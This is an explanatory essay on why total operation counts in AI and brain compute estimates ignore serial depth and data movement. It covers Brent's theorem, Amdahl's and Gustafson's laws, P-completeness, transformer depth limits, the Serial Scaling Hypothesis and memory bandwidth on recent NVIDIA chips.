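# Total operations versus parallelism: serial steps, memory and communication in estimates of AI compute

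## Why an operation count does not settle how much hardware is needed

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have tried to estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. They usually give a single figure in operations per second, and people forecasting when human-level AI will arrive have compared it with what the computers on sale can do.

The operation in question is most often the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores much as scientific notation does, as a string of digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. (Many engineers write FLOPS for the rate and FLOPs for the count, and readers easily mix up the two.)

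A machine's FLOP/s rating describes how fast it does arithmetic when all its arithmetic units are busy. Those units can sit idle because an operation has to wait for the result of an earlier one, or because the numbers it needs have not yet arrived from memory or another machine. Either delay can make a computer far too slow for a job, even if its rating is ample for the number of operations.

### Work, depth and the computation graph

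Computer scientists study the first kind of waiting by drawing the computation as a graph. Each operation is a node, with an arrow to every operation that uses its result. The arrows never form a loop, because no operation can depend on its own result.

In *Parallel Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, Blelloch and Maggs take two numbers from such a graph. The work is the total number of operations. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path along the arrows, where each operation needs the one before it. They call work divided by depth the parallelism, which is the average number of operations that a machine could carry out at once. A University of Washington course text defines work and depth as running times: work is the time the computation takes on one processor, and depth, which the course calls span, is the time it takes on an unlimited number of processors.

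Adding sixteen numbers shows the difference between work and depth. Someone with a pocket calculator keeps a running total and makes 15 additions, each of which needs the previous total, so the work and the depth are both 15. Blelloch and Maggs instead add the numbers in pairs, with eight additions at once, then four on the results, then two, then one. The work is still 15, but the depth is 4. Eight adders can finish the job in four steps, and a ninth would not make it faster. For a million numbers, both methods make 999,999 additions, but the running total has a depth of 999,999 and the pairing method has a depth of 20.

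An algorithm's depth cannot be determined from its number of operations, and some problems have no shallow method. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others, so the solver has to reason through a long chain. A stack of easy puzzles may take as many operations in total as one hard puzzle, yet extra processors speed up only the stack. The example is an illustration, and they measured nothing with it. They also criticize research on how AI models improve with scale for commonly giving computation as a single FLOP figure, as if width and depth were interchangeable.

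### Two computations of the same size

A machine with a million processors, each doing 10^9 operations per second, is rated at 10^15 operations per second. If two computations each require 10^15 operations, the machine should finish either one in one second, going by the count alone.

The first has a depth of 1,000. If its operations are spread evenly over the steps, each step contains 10^12 operations that do not depend on one another. Each processor performs a million of them in a millisecond, so the thousand steps take one second, which matches the estimate from the operation count.

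The second has a depth of 10^12. Each step has only 1,000 independent operations on average, so 999,000 of the million processors are idle. One processor does 10^9 operations per second, so 10^12 operations that must run one after another take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. Adding processors would not shorten this, since the machine already cannot use most of the ones it has.

| Processors | Time at depth 1,000 | Time at depth 10^12 |
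|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| 1 million | 1 second | 1,000 seconds |
| 1 billion | 0.001 seconds | 1,000 seconds |

The table assumes that operations spread evenly over the steps and that data moves instantly. The two computations behave identically on up to a thousand processors, so tests on small machines would not reveal the difference.

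A faster processor would shorten the second computation. A machine with 1,000 processors, each doing 10^12 operations per second, one after another, would have the same rating of 10^15 FLOP/s and would finish in one second. No such processor exists, but the comparison shows that two machines with equal FLOP/s can differ a thousandfold in how long they take on the same task.

Whether the 17 minutes matter depends on whether the user cares more about latency, the time until one result is ready, or throughput, the number of results per second. Suppose the user has a thousand separate copies of the deep computation to run, each on different data. The million processors can run all of them at once, with a thousand processors per copy, and finish in 1,000 seconds. Throughput is then one result per second, the rate predicted from the operation count, but latency is still 1,000 seconds. An operation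 count can therefore predict a machine's daily output well even when it is a very bad guide to the wait for a particular result. Blelloch and Maggs give weather forecasting as an example where latency is critical, because a forecast is worthless once the weather has arrived.

### The time it takes to move data

The arrows in the graph don't show how far data has to travel. The simplest models of parallel computing assume that any processor can reach any piece of data in one step, though Blelloch and Maggs acknowledge that no real machine can do this. Real processors hold a little data close by, fetch more from a separate memory, and get the rest over a network.

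Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass between a processor and its memory. It can limit the speed of a computation that has few operations but a lot of data, leaving the arithmetic units idle while data arrives. Internode bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass between the separate processors or machines of a cluster. Networks also have latency, the time a message takes to cross, which more bandwidth does not reduce.

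Memory bandwidth can limit ordinary AI work more than arithmetic speed does. *MLSYSIM* (2026) presents a tool for modelling such limits and applies it to Llama-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, as it writes text for one user. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token (a word or part of a word). The tool estimates that 10% more memory bandwidth would cut the time per token by 8.8%, while 10% more peak FLOP/s would make no difference. It can also calculate the hardware needed to meet a deadline. To produce a token every 50 milliseconds, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 2,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1.4 times what Nvidia's A100 chip supplies. This figure is the model's size in memory divided by the time allowed, so it does not depend on the number of operations.

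Those figures are calculated, but measured running times support the same conclusion. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026), a replication study, timed convolutional layers, the parts of an image-recognition network that slide a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across a picture. In the setup tested, FLOPs did not reliably predict how long a layer took, and time did not always rise in proportion to them. One cause was that a slightly larger input can fill the chip's cache, its small store of nearby data, and force extra trips to main memory, so that a few more operations take considerably more time. The study also partly confirmed an earlier finding that operations added by enlarging the picture are generally easier to run in parallel than those added by enlarging the kernel. These effects vary with the chip and the software library, so one setup cannot show how large they are elsewhere.

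### Why forecasters use one number

Despite these limits, a single operation count has real advantages. The first is that anyone can work it out. *FLOPs vs Real Work* says the measure is popular partly because a researcher can calculate it without running the model. This matters even more for the brain, since there is no program to run.

The usual method starts from the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, through its synapses. In the simplest account, each synapse has a weight, and a spike through it adds that weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. That addition is one FLOP. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, notes of conversations with a scientist at Google DeepMind, sets out this reasoning, and Marblestone accepts one FLOP per spike as a low-end figure. Carlsmith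 cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections per neuron and about one firing per second to get 10^15 FLOP/s, with a warning about many poorly understood complications.

That is also the rating of the million-processor machine above. The match doesn't show that such a machine could keep up with a brain, because the multiplication discards all information about order. With an average of one firing per second, the product is the same whether a second contains ten rounds of signals or a thousand, each round waiting for the one before.

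A second attraction of operation counts is that they can be compared with the speeds and prices of real computers. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts on the date when available hardware would match the brain, so they needed a unit that applied to both. In 2020 Carlsmith could compare his estimates with a V100, a graphics processor of about 10^14 FLOP/s that sold for roughly $10,000, and with the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which ran at about 4×10^17 FLOP/s and cost $1 billion. Fugaku cost about 25 times as much per FLOP/s, since 4,000 V100s would equal its rating for about $40 million. Much of that difference may have nothing to do with data movement, because the billion dollars includes six years of technology development and the chips are of different kinds. But a supercomputer also includes a memory system and a network that a collection of separate graphics processors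 lacks.

There is also a sound economic argument for counting operations. Blelloch and Maggs call work the most important measure of an algorithm's cost in most cases, because the price of a computer is roughly proportional to its number of processors, and the price of using it is roughly proportional to the number of processors multiplied by the time. The argument holds as long as the processors stay busy. When run on 1,000 processors, the deep computation above costs no more than the shallow one, but running it on a million would cost a thousand times as much and be no faster.

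Carlsmith used FLOP/s mainly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra was studying how much computation it would take to train various kinds of AI systems, and her framework needed brain estimates in FLOP/s as an input. Operation counts suit that purpose because they can be added and multiplied. He gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP on one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train. Depths do not combine so simply, because they add when two computations run in succession, but when the two run side by side the total depth is just that of the deeper one.

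### What the single number takes for granted

Carlsmith acknowledges that computational power has many dimensions, including the amount of memory at different levels of accessibility and the speed at which information moves from place to place. If these fall short, the units that do the arithmetic sit idle. As he understands it, FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. To isolate the arithmetic, he makes an idealizing assumption that the computer has enough of everything else to "make full use" of its FLOP/s and loses little to overheads. He therefore says that nobody can conclude from his estimates alone which actual computers would be enough.

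He also sensibly rules out unrealistic amounts of other resources. With a large enough memory, a programmer could store the right response to every possible input in a look-up table, and the machine would do hardly any arithmetic. Too little memory can increase the number of operations. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, in his simulation of a brain, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights and so had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Marblestone makes a related point about the brain, which keeps long-term memory and computation in the same place. A conventional computer that stored the same data in separate memory might need many additional operations to locate and update it. The number of operations therefore depends on the things the assumption sets aside.

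The assumption covers depth less easily than memory or bandwidth. A buyer can get more memory, but extra processors, memory or cables do not shorten a chain of dependent operations. On the million-processor machine, the deep computation would leave 999 of every 1,000 processors idle even if data moved instantly. Carlsmith's wording, "make full use" of a FLOP/s rating, implicitly requires the computation to contain enough independent operations to keep every unit busy.

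The list of computational resources in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* also leaves out the order of operations. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, sorts resources into memory, communication and number of operations, categories that he finds useful across many theoretical models of computing. Multiplying neurons by synapses by firing rate estimates only the number of operations. A fuller estimate of hardware also has to include how many of those operations must happen one after another, and how much data has to move how far.

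## Serial dependency chains and the minimum number of steps

### Time on a limited number of processors

A computation's work and depth limit how fast a machine can run it. A machine with P processors, each doing one operation per step, needs at least work/P steps. It also needs at least as many steps as the depth, because each operation on the longest dependency chain has to wait for the one before it. The number of steps is therefore at least the larger of work/P and the depth.

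Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that a machine can get close to that limit. He started from the schedule that an unlimited number of processors would follow, which takes as many steps as the depth. A machine with P processors can imitate each of those steps by doing its operations in batches of P. If a step contains 10 operations and P is 4, it needs three batches, and the last one is half empty. Rounding up in this way costs less than one extra step for each original step. Adding up all the batches gives

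time ≤ depth + (work − depth)/P

which is never more than work/P + depth. The sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger one, so the upper limit is at most double the lower limit.

Four adders, for example, can sum sixteen numbers in pairs in five steps. The first eight additions take two steps, and each of the three later rounds takes one. The lower limit is 4 steps, and Brent's upper limit is 6.75.

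The operations in the two computations of 10^15 operations described above were assumed to be spread evenly over the steps. Brent's result holds however unevenly they are spread. On a million processors at 10^9 steps per second, the shallow computation takes one second, to within a millionth of a second, and the deep one takes between 1,000 and 1,001 seconds. Brent ignored the time it takes to fetch data, store results and pass messages between processors, so real machines take longer than his upper limit.

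### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Programmers often don't know the depth of a program, but they may know what share of it is serial. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for what he called data management housekeeping. That share had barely changed in ten years, and the housekeeping appeared to be sequential. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it by a factor of three. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. If a fifth of a program is serial, the program can't run more than five times faster, because that fifth takes as long as before even if everything else takes no time.

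Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writes out the formula that now carries Amdahl's name. If s is the share of one processor's running time that goes on serial parts, and N is the number of processors, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the work is serial, ten processors give a speed-up of 6.9 and a hundred give 16.8, but the speed-up cannot exceed 20 with any number of processors. The same limit follows from the depth, because if 5% of the operations form a chain, the depth is at least a twentieth of the work, and at most 20 processors can be busy on average.

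Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs calculated the stress in a beam, waves on a surface and an unstable fluid flow. The serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but they reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

Gustafson's explanation was that people who get a larger machine usually run a larger problem on it. They choose a finer grid, for instance, and keep the running time about the same. The parallel part of the program grows with the problem, while the serial part, such as loading the program, hardly grows. He therefore measured the serial share s′ on the parallel machine, and compared its time with the time one processor would need for the enlarged problem. This gives

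scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

| Processors | Same problem, 5% of one processor's time is serial | Enlarged problem, 5% of the parallel machine's time is serial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 1 million | 20.0 | 950,000 |

The two formulas are consistent. In the third row, the serial work takes 5% of the parallel machine's time, but only about 0.005% of the time one processor would need for the enlarged problem. With the smaller share as s, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950.

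Gustafson's formula applies when the user wants a bigger or more detailed answer in the same time, and Amdahl's applies when the user wants the same answer sooner, which engineers call strong scaling. Gustafson also lists the number of time steps among the things that users increase on a larger machine. But if each time step starts from the result of the last, extra steps lengthen the chain without adding work that more processors could do in parallel. A brain has a fixed number of neurons, so simulating one in real time is a problem of fixed size, and Amdahl's formula applies.

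### Shortening a chain by changing the algorithm

Both formulas take the program as given. A different algorithm for the same problem can have a much smaller depth, as with adding numbers in pairs, which reduces the depth from n − 1 to log2 n. (The logarithm log2 n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1, and is about 20 for a million.)

No method that adds two values at a time can take fewer steps than that, which Brent shows with what he calls a fan-in argument. After one step, a result can depend on at most two inputs, after two steps on four, and after k steps on 2^k. The total depends on all n inputs, so k must be at least log2 n. The minimum number of serial steps for this problem is therefore known exactly.

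The MIT lecture notes *Parallel Prefix* (2004) point out that real machines rarely have one processor per number. With 32 processors and 32,000 numbers, each processor first adds its own 1,000 numbers, which takes 999 steps. Combining the 32 partial totals in pairs takes only five more, so at that size the time depends almost entirely on the amount of work.

A method called parallel prefix, or scan, finds running totals without going one by one, even though each total seems to need the one before. For the numbers 1 to 8, the running totals are 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 36. The method first adds neighbors in pairs to get 3, 7, 11 and 15. It adds those in pairs to get 10 and 26, and then adds these two to get 36. It now has the totals after two, four and eight numbers, which are 3, 10 and 36, and works backwards to fill in the gaps. The total after six is 10 + 11 = 21. In a last step, it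 finds the totals after three, five and seven numbers at the same time, as 3 + 3, 10 + 5 and 21 + 7.

A parallel scan, which computes running totals, takes five steps instead of seven for eight numbers, but needs 11 additions instead of seven. For a million numbers, it takes about 40 steps instead of 999,999, with about twice as many additions. Another version takes only 20 steps but needs around 20 million additions. Lecture notes from NYU describe a simple divide-and-conquer version that also does about n × log2 n additions, because it updates half the list again at every level. On a machine with few processors, the extra additions can take more time than the shorter chain saves.

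A scan works for any operation where the grouping doesn't matter, so that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Some of these operations don't look like sums. For example, when someone adds two long numbers by hand, whether a column carries a 1 depends on the column to its right. But a machine can compute how each column will behave before any carries are known: it always produces a carry, never produces one, or passes on whatever arrives. A pair of neighboring columns also behaves in one of these three ways, so a scan can combine the descriptions in pairs and find all the carries in a number of steps proportional to log2 n. The notes from MIT describe a way to do this by multiplying small matrices.

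Brent applied a similar idea to arithmetic expressions with many nested brackets, which people normally evaluate from the innermost bracket outward. He picks a part X near the middle and rewrites the whole expression as (A·X + B)/(C·X + D), where A, B, C and D don't contain X, so the machine can compute them at the same time as X. By repeating this, the machine can evaluate any expression with n variables in about 4 × log2 n steps. For a million variables, that is about 80 steps, though it may take ten million operations, compared with 999,999 for the direct method.

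The shorter method can also be less accurate. Brent reports that fast evaluation keeps rounding errors under control when an expression contains no division, but that his method sometimes fails to do so when there is division. He left open whether any method can evaluate all expressions with division both this fast and reliably. The MIT notes describe a parallel method for inverting a matrix that repeatedly multiplies the matrix by itself. The numbers tend to grow towards infinity or shrink towards zero, which makes the method unstable in practice.

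### Problems with no known shortcut

The carrying trick works because a description of two columns is as short as a description of one. In many chains the description gets longer with every step it covers, so a scan offers no advantage.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, in which the task is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its inputs. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order. Summarizing a block of gates in advance would mean listing its output for every combination of inputs, and each additional input doubles the length of the list.

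Computer scientists sort such problems into classes. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. TC contains those that a circuit can solve with a number of gates bounded by a fixed power of n and a depth bounded by a fixed power of log n. With a million inputs, the square of log2 n is about 400 and the cube is about 8,000, so these circuits are very shallow for their size. TC0 is the smaller class for which a fixed depth is enough for any input length.

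The gates in these circuits are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates can take any number of inputs, so the log2 n limit for adding two values at a time doesn't apply.

A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a highly parallel method. The circuit value problem is P-complete, so if it had a shallow circuit, every problem in P would have one. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, the standard book on the subject, write that P-complete problems "all appear to lack highly parallel solutions", but nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC.

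The evidence that TC is smaller than P is a long record of failed attempts to find parallel methods for some problems in P. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Parallel complexity theory*, another set of lecture notes, explains why P-completeness makes this record more convincing. Failure on one problem could be bad luck, but a parallel method for a P-complete problem would also give parallel methods for every other problem in P that researchers have failed to parallelize. Most specialists therefore accept the conjecture, much as they accept the more famous one that P differs from NP.

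Depth can nearly always be traded for size if the size may grow exponentially. Rule 110, a cellular automaton that Liu and colleagues discuss, is a good example. It is a row of black and white cells. At each tick, every cell takes a new color that depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors, so eight rules cover all the cases. With the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so predicting a cell many ticks ahead is believed to have no highly parallel solution.

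A programmer could still skip ticks by using a lookup table. A cell's color ten ticks from now depends on 21 cells, which have 2^21 possible patterns, so a table with about two million entries would cut the number of steps tenfold. Skipping a hundred ticks would take a table with 2^201 entries, or about 3×10^60. Liu and colleagues treat such solutions as too inefficient to count, which is reasonable because each additional tick makes the table four times larger.

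They call a problem "parallel" if it is in TC and "inherently serial" if it isn't. The second term sounds stronger than it is, because a problem outside TC may still allow a lot of parallelism. Its depth must grow faster than any power of log n, but could still be √n, which is only a million when n is 10^12. It may also involve many operations at each step. To find a cell in row one million of Rule 110, a machine has to update about 10^12 cells in a million steps, which can keep a million processors busy on average. Microsoft's *P-complete and the limits of parallelization* says that extra cores may bring no significant benefit on inherently sequential problems, which is a stronger claim than the theory supports. For a hardware estimate, the number of steps a problem needs and the time each step takes are more useful than the problem's class.

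### The depth of one pass through a transformer

The same classes apply to neural networks. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens of its input at once. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model with 96 layers can process a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 steps during training, if each layer counts as one step. To write a text of that length, the model has to finish each token before starting the next, which takes 96 × 32,768 steps, or about 3.1 million.

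Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC0 if the number of digits in the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical, so the limit probably doesn't come from rounding. Both results concern a fixed network given longer and longer inputs. They don't show that a particular network will fail on a particular puzzle, since it may have enough layers for puzzles of that length.

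Tracking five cups through a series of shuffles is an example of a task that exceeds this limit. Given a list of n shuffles, a solver has to say where each cup ends up. The solver can combine the shuffles in pairs, which takes about log2 n rounds, or 20 rounds for a million shuffles. Doing it in a fixed number of rounds would amount to memorizing the answer to every possible list. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cups, so ten shuffles make 6×10^20 lists. Liu and colleagues say that a single pass through a transformer can't solve this problem for lists of every length, which follows if TC0 is smaller than the next class up, as researchers suspect. The limit on a transformer pass therefore affects some problems that aren't inherently serial and that a parallel computer handles easily.

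One of two common ways to give a model more depth is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps and reads them back before answering. Each token requires another pass through all the layers. If the number of tokens is allowed to grow as a power of the input size, a transformer can in principle solve every problem in P. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that tracking a changing situation this way may waste computation and use up the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account.

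The other way is recurrence. A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, so its depth grows with the text. It can solve the cup problem by storing the result of every pair of shuffles and applying them in order. In the usual stacked design, each layer needs only its own previous state and the output of the layer below, so the second layer can work on the first token while the first layer reads the second token. The longest chain for a 96-layer network reading n tokens is therefore n + 95 steps. Liu and colleagues give 96n steps, which is too high for this design.

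Even so, that is far more than the 96 steps a transformer takes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a central reason recurrent networks were hard to scale up, since so many serial steps left too much of the hardware idle.

State-space models, such as Mamba, were designed to get around this. They also carry a state from token to token, but the update is linear, so a scan can compute the states in parallel. *Rational Transductors* (2026) timed a related design against an ordinary recurrent network, comparing only the layers that pass information between tokens. The scan was faster on sequences longer than 512 tokens and still ran well at 32,000. The recurrent network was faster on shorter sequences, even though it processed tokens one at a time.

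The gain in speed comes with a limit on what the model can compute. The main types of state-space model have the same limit as a transformer and can't solve the cup problem in one pass either. Merrill and Sabharwal had suggested that any model parallel enough to train at massive scale would probably have similar restrictions. They didn't prove this, but the state-space models proposed so far are consistent with it.

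### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Liu and colleagues drew a general claim about AI from these results. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modeling things that change over time, require more sequential computation for progress, and that adding parallel computation isn't enough. They propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: cellular automata, the mechanics of many moving bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering.

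The evidence for the four is uneven. It is strongest for cellular automata, because Rule 110 can imitate any computer. For moving bodies, Liu and colleagues rely on a proof that billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can form a computer. On a companion website, they contrast one ball in a box with five. A formula gives a single ball's position at any later time, but with five, each collision depends on earlier ones. The contrast is intuitive, but the proof needs enough balls and walls to build a computer, so it doesn't show that five balls in a plain box are inherently serial.

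For decisions, they proved a new theorem about a game built for the proof. The player sees a diagram of AND and OR gates and, next to it, a simple chain of gates of known length. The player picks one of the two and then tries to select the deepest gate in it that outputs 1. A good player's choices against chains of different lengths reveal roughly how deep the 1s go in the diagram, and even approximating that depth is P-complete. Therefore, if TC is smaller than P, no highly parallel player can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score. They conjecture that similar cases are fairly common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

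The argument for inherent seriality is weakest for mathematical question answering. It is based on school word problems, which can be drawn as graphs of calculations that resemble the circuit value problem. But the resemblance is close only if the solver uses some intermediate results more than once. Otherwise, the calculation is an ordinary arithmetic expression, which Brent's method can evaluate in about 4 × log2 n steps once someone has written it down. Liu and colleagues say only that mathematical question answering is "likely" inherently serial.

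They then sort the main types of model by whether they can be parallelized and whether they can solve inherently serial problems.

| Method | Runs in parallel? | Can solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward networks | Yes | No |
| Transformers, single pass | Yes | No |
| State-space models, single pass | Yes | No |
| Recurrent networks | No | Yes |
| Repeated layers | No | Yes |
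| Chain of thought | No | Yes |
| Diffusion models with a fixed-depth network | Not so far | No |

"Yes" in the last column means that the method has enough depth in principle, but a trained model may not use it. The entry for repeated layers also depends on the number of repeats. A transformer that repeats its layers about log2 n times can solve problems in the class just above TC0, which is still within TC. Solving inherently serial problems requires the number of repeats to grow faster.

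The last row concerns diffusion models, which generate an image or text by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over many steps, each a pass through the same network. Liu and colleagues prove that if one pass is limited to TC0, the whole process is too, even with infinitely many steps. This is the paper's most surprising result, because the process looks like a long serial computation.

The proof relies on an earlier result about how quickly diffusion converges. After T steps, the gap between what the model produces and the ideal distribution is at most

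c × ( d × (log T)³/T + ε × √(log T) )

where d is roughly the number of dimensions in which the answer can vary, ε is the average error of the trained network, and c is a constant. The first term shrinks quickly as T grows. If d stays the same for larger problems and ε is small enough, some fixed number of steps is enough to get the right answer more than half the time. A fixed number of passes through a network of fixed depth still has a fixed depth. Running many copies side by side and taking a majority vote then removes the remaining randomness.

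The theorem assumes that the network was trained well on the usual diffusion objective, and that the answer doesn't gain dimensions as problems get larger. A long text may not meet the second assumption. The proof shows only that a suitable set of random numbers for the majority vote exists, but finding it could take exponential time.

Liu and colleagues point out that, in practice, diffusion models stop improving after relatively few steps. Image generation levels off at about 300 steps, and a text model scored about the same with 32 steps as with 1,024. We would expect this from the theorem, but a task that never needed much depth would produce the same pattern.

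### Limits of the hypothesis

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction between serial and parallel problems would collapse if someone proved that TC equals P. On the companion website they call the assumption that TC and P differ "a belief, not a theorem". The same page lists cellular automata and the other examples as "proven" to lie outside TC0, which is true only if that belief is correct. They add that for problems harder than P, the amount of computation matters more than its order.

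They also concede that their results are about the worst case. A problem can be inherently serial in general even if a parallel method handles most of the examples people meet in practice. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a thesis on what it calls parallel Newton methods, reports that these methods can parallelize many computations researchers had called inherently sequential, including recurrent networks with nonlinear updates. The methods guess every state in a chain, correct all the guesses at once by treating the updates as if they were linear, and repeat until the guesses stop changing. The time saved depends on how many rounds of correction a chain needs. If small errors grow at every step, as with colliding balls, the chain may need so many rounds that the method is no faster.

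This weakens the "No" for recurrent networks in the table, and it is a reason not to classify a computation by how it looks when written as a loop. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is consistent with some long chains being avoidable. Transformers can also learn shortcuts in training, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* lists associative scans among them.

Liu and colleagues also concede that an approximate answer may be easy to find in parallel when the exact one isn't. In their example, predicting where every air particle in a room will be in ten seconds is a serial problem, but predicting the temperature and pressure doesn't require following individual particles. This could matter a great deal for a brain simulation, since it is unclear how much detail has to be right. But their theorem about the game with gates shows that approximation doesn't always help, because finding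 even a rough answer in that game is P-complete.

Some later work presents measurements as support for the hypothesis. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) counted the reasoning tokens that a Gemini model used on planning puzzles. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. The paper infers that the model was simulating the plan one step at a time. That is plausible, but the token count reflects the depth of the method the model used, and a method with fewer serial steps may exist. Adding a list of numbers one by one on a calculator also takes time proportional to the length of the list, but adding pairs of numbers at the same time would be faster.

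Experiments with language models have given mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite mathematics tests where longer chains of reasoning beat majority votes among shorter ones, while *ParaThinker* (2025) found that a small model stopped benefiting from longer chains and attributes this to the strategy of reasoning along a single path. Liu and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They say more empirical work is needed to determine how serial real tasks are, and suggest testing them with different ratios of serial to parallel computation.

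## Locality: memory bandwidth and bandwidth between machines

A chip's arithmetic units can sit almost idle even on a computation with a depth of one. Suppose a program adds two lists of a billion numbers, item by item. No addition depends on another, so a billion adders could finish in one step, but a real chip has to fetch the numbers from memory. NVIDIA's Rubin, a 2026 graphics processor for data centers, has general arithmetic units that can do 130 trillion FLOP/s on four-byte numbers and memory that can move 22 terabytes per second (TB/s), according to specifications that Wccftech reproduces. Each addition reads two numbers and writes one, moving 12 bytes, so the memory can support about 1.8 trillion additions per second, or 1.4% of what the arithmetic units could do.

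### The path to an arithmetic unit

A number stored on another machine reaches a Rubin chip over the data center's network, or over a faster direct link called NVLink if it comes from one of the other 71 chips in the same rack. It goes first into the chip's main memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, then into much smaller memories on the processor itself, and finally into an arithmetic unit.

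| Source of the data | Bandwidth into one chip | FLOP the chip could do while one byte arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Another rack, over the network | 0.2 TB/s | 20,000 |
| Another chip in the rack, over NVLink | 1.8 TB/s | 2,200 |
| The chip's main memory | 22 TB/s | 182 |

The network figure comes from Hashrate Index, a trade site. NVIDIA advertises 3.6 TB/s for NVLink, but that counts traffic in both directions, so the table gives half. The last column uses the chip's peak of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s for multiplying matrices of two-byte numbers. Dividing NVIDIA's total for a cluster of 40,000 Rubins by the number of chips gives the same figure.

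The on-chip memories are fast but small. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, examined the B200, a chip from the generation before Rubin. Each of its 148 processing blocks has 256 kilobytes of memory reserved for the units that multiply matrices, for a total of about 38 megabytes, roughly a five-thousandth of the chip's 192 gigabytes of main memory. They report a read bandwidth of 16 TB/s for the reserved memory but don't make clear whether that is for one block or the whole chip.

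Latency also grows with distance. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured it with a chain of reads in which each read returns the address of the next, so the chip must finish one before starting the next. On the H800, a chip two generations older than Rubin, a read took about 30 clock cycles from the nearest on-chip memory and 656 from main memory. Reads from the cache shared by the whole chip took roughly 200 to 500 cycles on the H800 and an older chip. Arithmetic is much quicker. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that a B200 multiplies two small blocks of numbers, which takes some 65,000 multiplications and additions, in about 11 cycles.

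At 1.7 billion cycles per second, which is typical of these chips, 656 cycles last about 0.4 microseconds. A chip can hide this delay by requesting data long before it needs it. To use the full bandwidth, the amount of data in transit at any moment must equal the bandwidth multiplied by the latency. For Rubin, that is about 9 megabytes, or more than four million two-byte numbers, if its latency is similar. This works only if the addresses are known in advance. A program that follows a chain of addresses, where each read gives the location of the next, gets one number every 0.4 microseconds, and extra bandwidth doesn't speed it up.

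Moving data also takes energy, and more over longer wires. Lockwood lists a B200 that draws 1,000 watts and performs 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, which is at most 0.44 picojoules per FLOP, including everything else on the chip. NVIDIA lists 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth for a system of eight B200s, or 8 TB/s each. A program that does one FLOP per byte it reads can therefore reach only 8 trillion FLOP/s on each chip. If the chip still drew 1,000 watts, each FLOP would take 125 picojoules, about 280 times as much. The actual increase is smaller, because idle units draw less power.

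### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Whether memory limits a program depends on how often it uses each byte. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a program does per byte it moves from memory. The roofline model combines it with two properties of the chip:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Attainable speed rises with arithmetic intensity and then levels off. For two-byte matrix multiplication on Rubin, it levels off at an intensity of 4,000/22, or about 182 FLOP per byte. Below that, memory bandwidth limits the speed.

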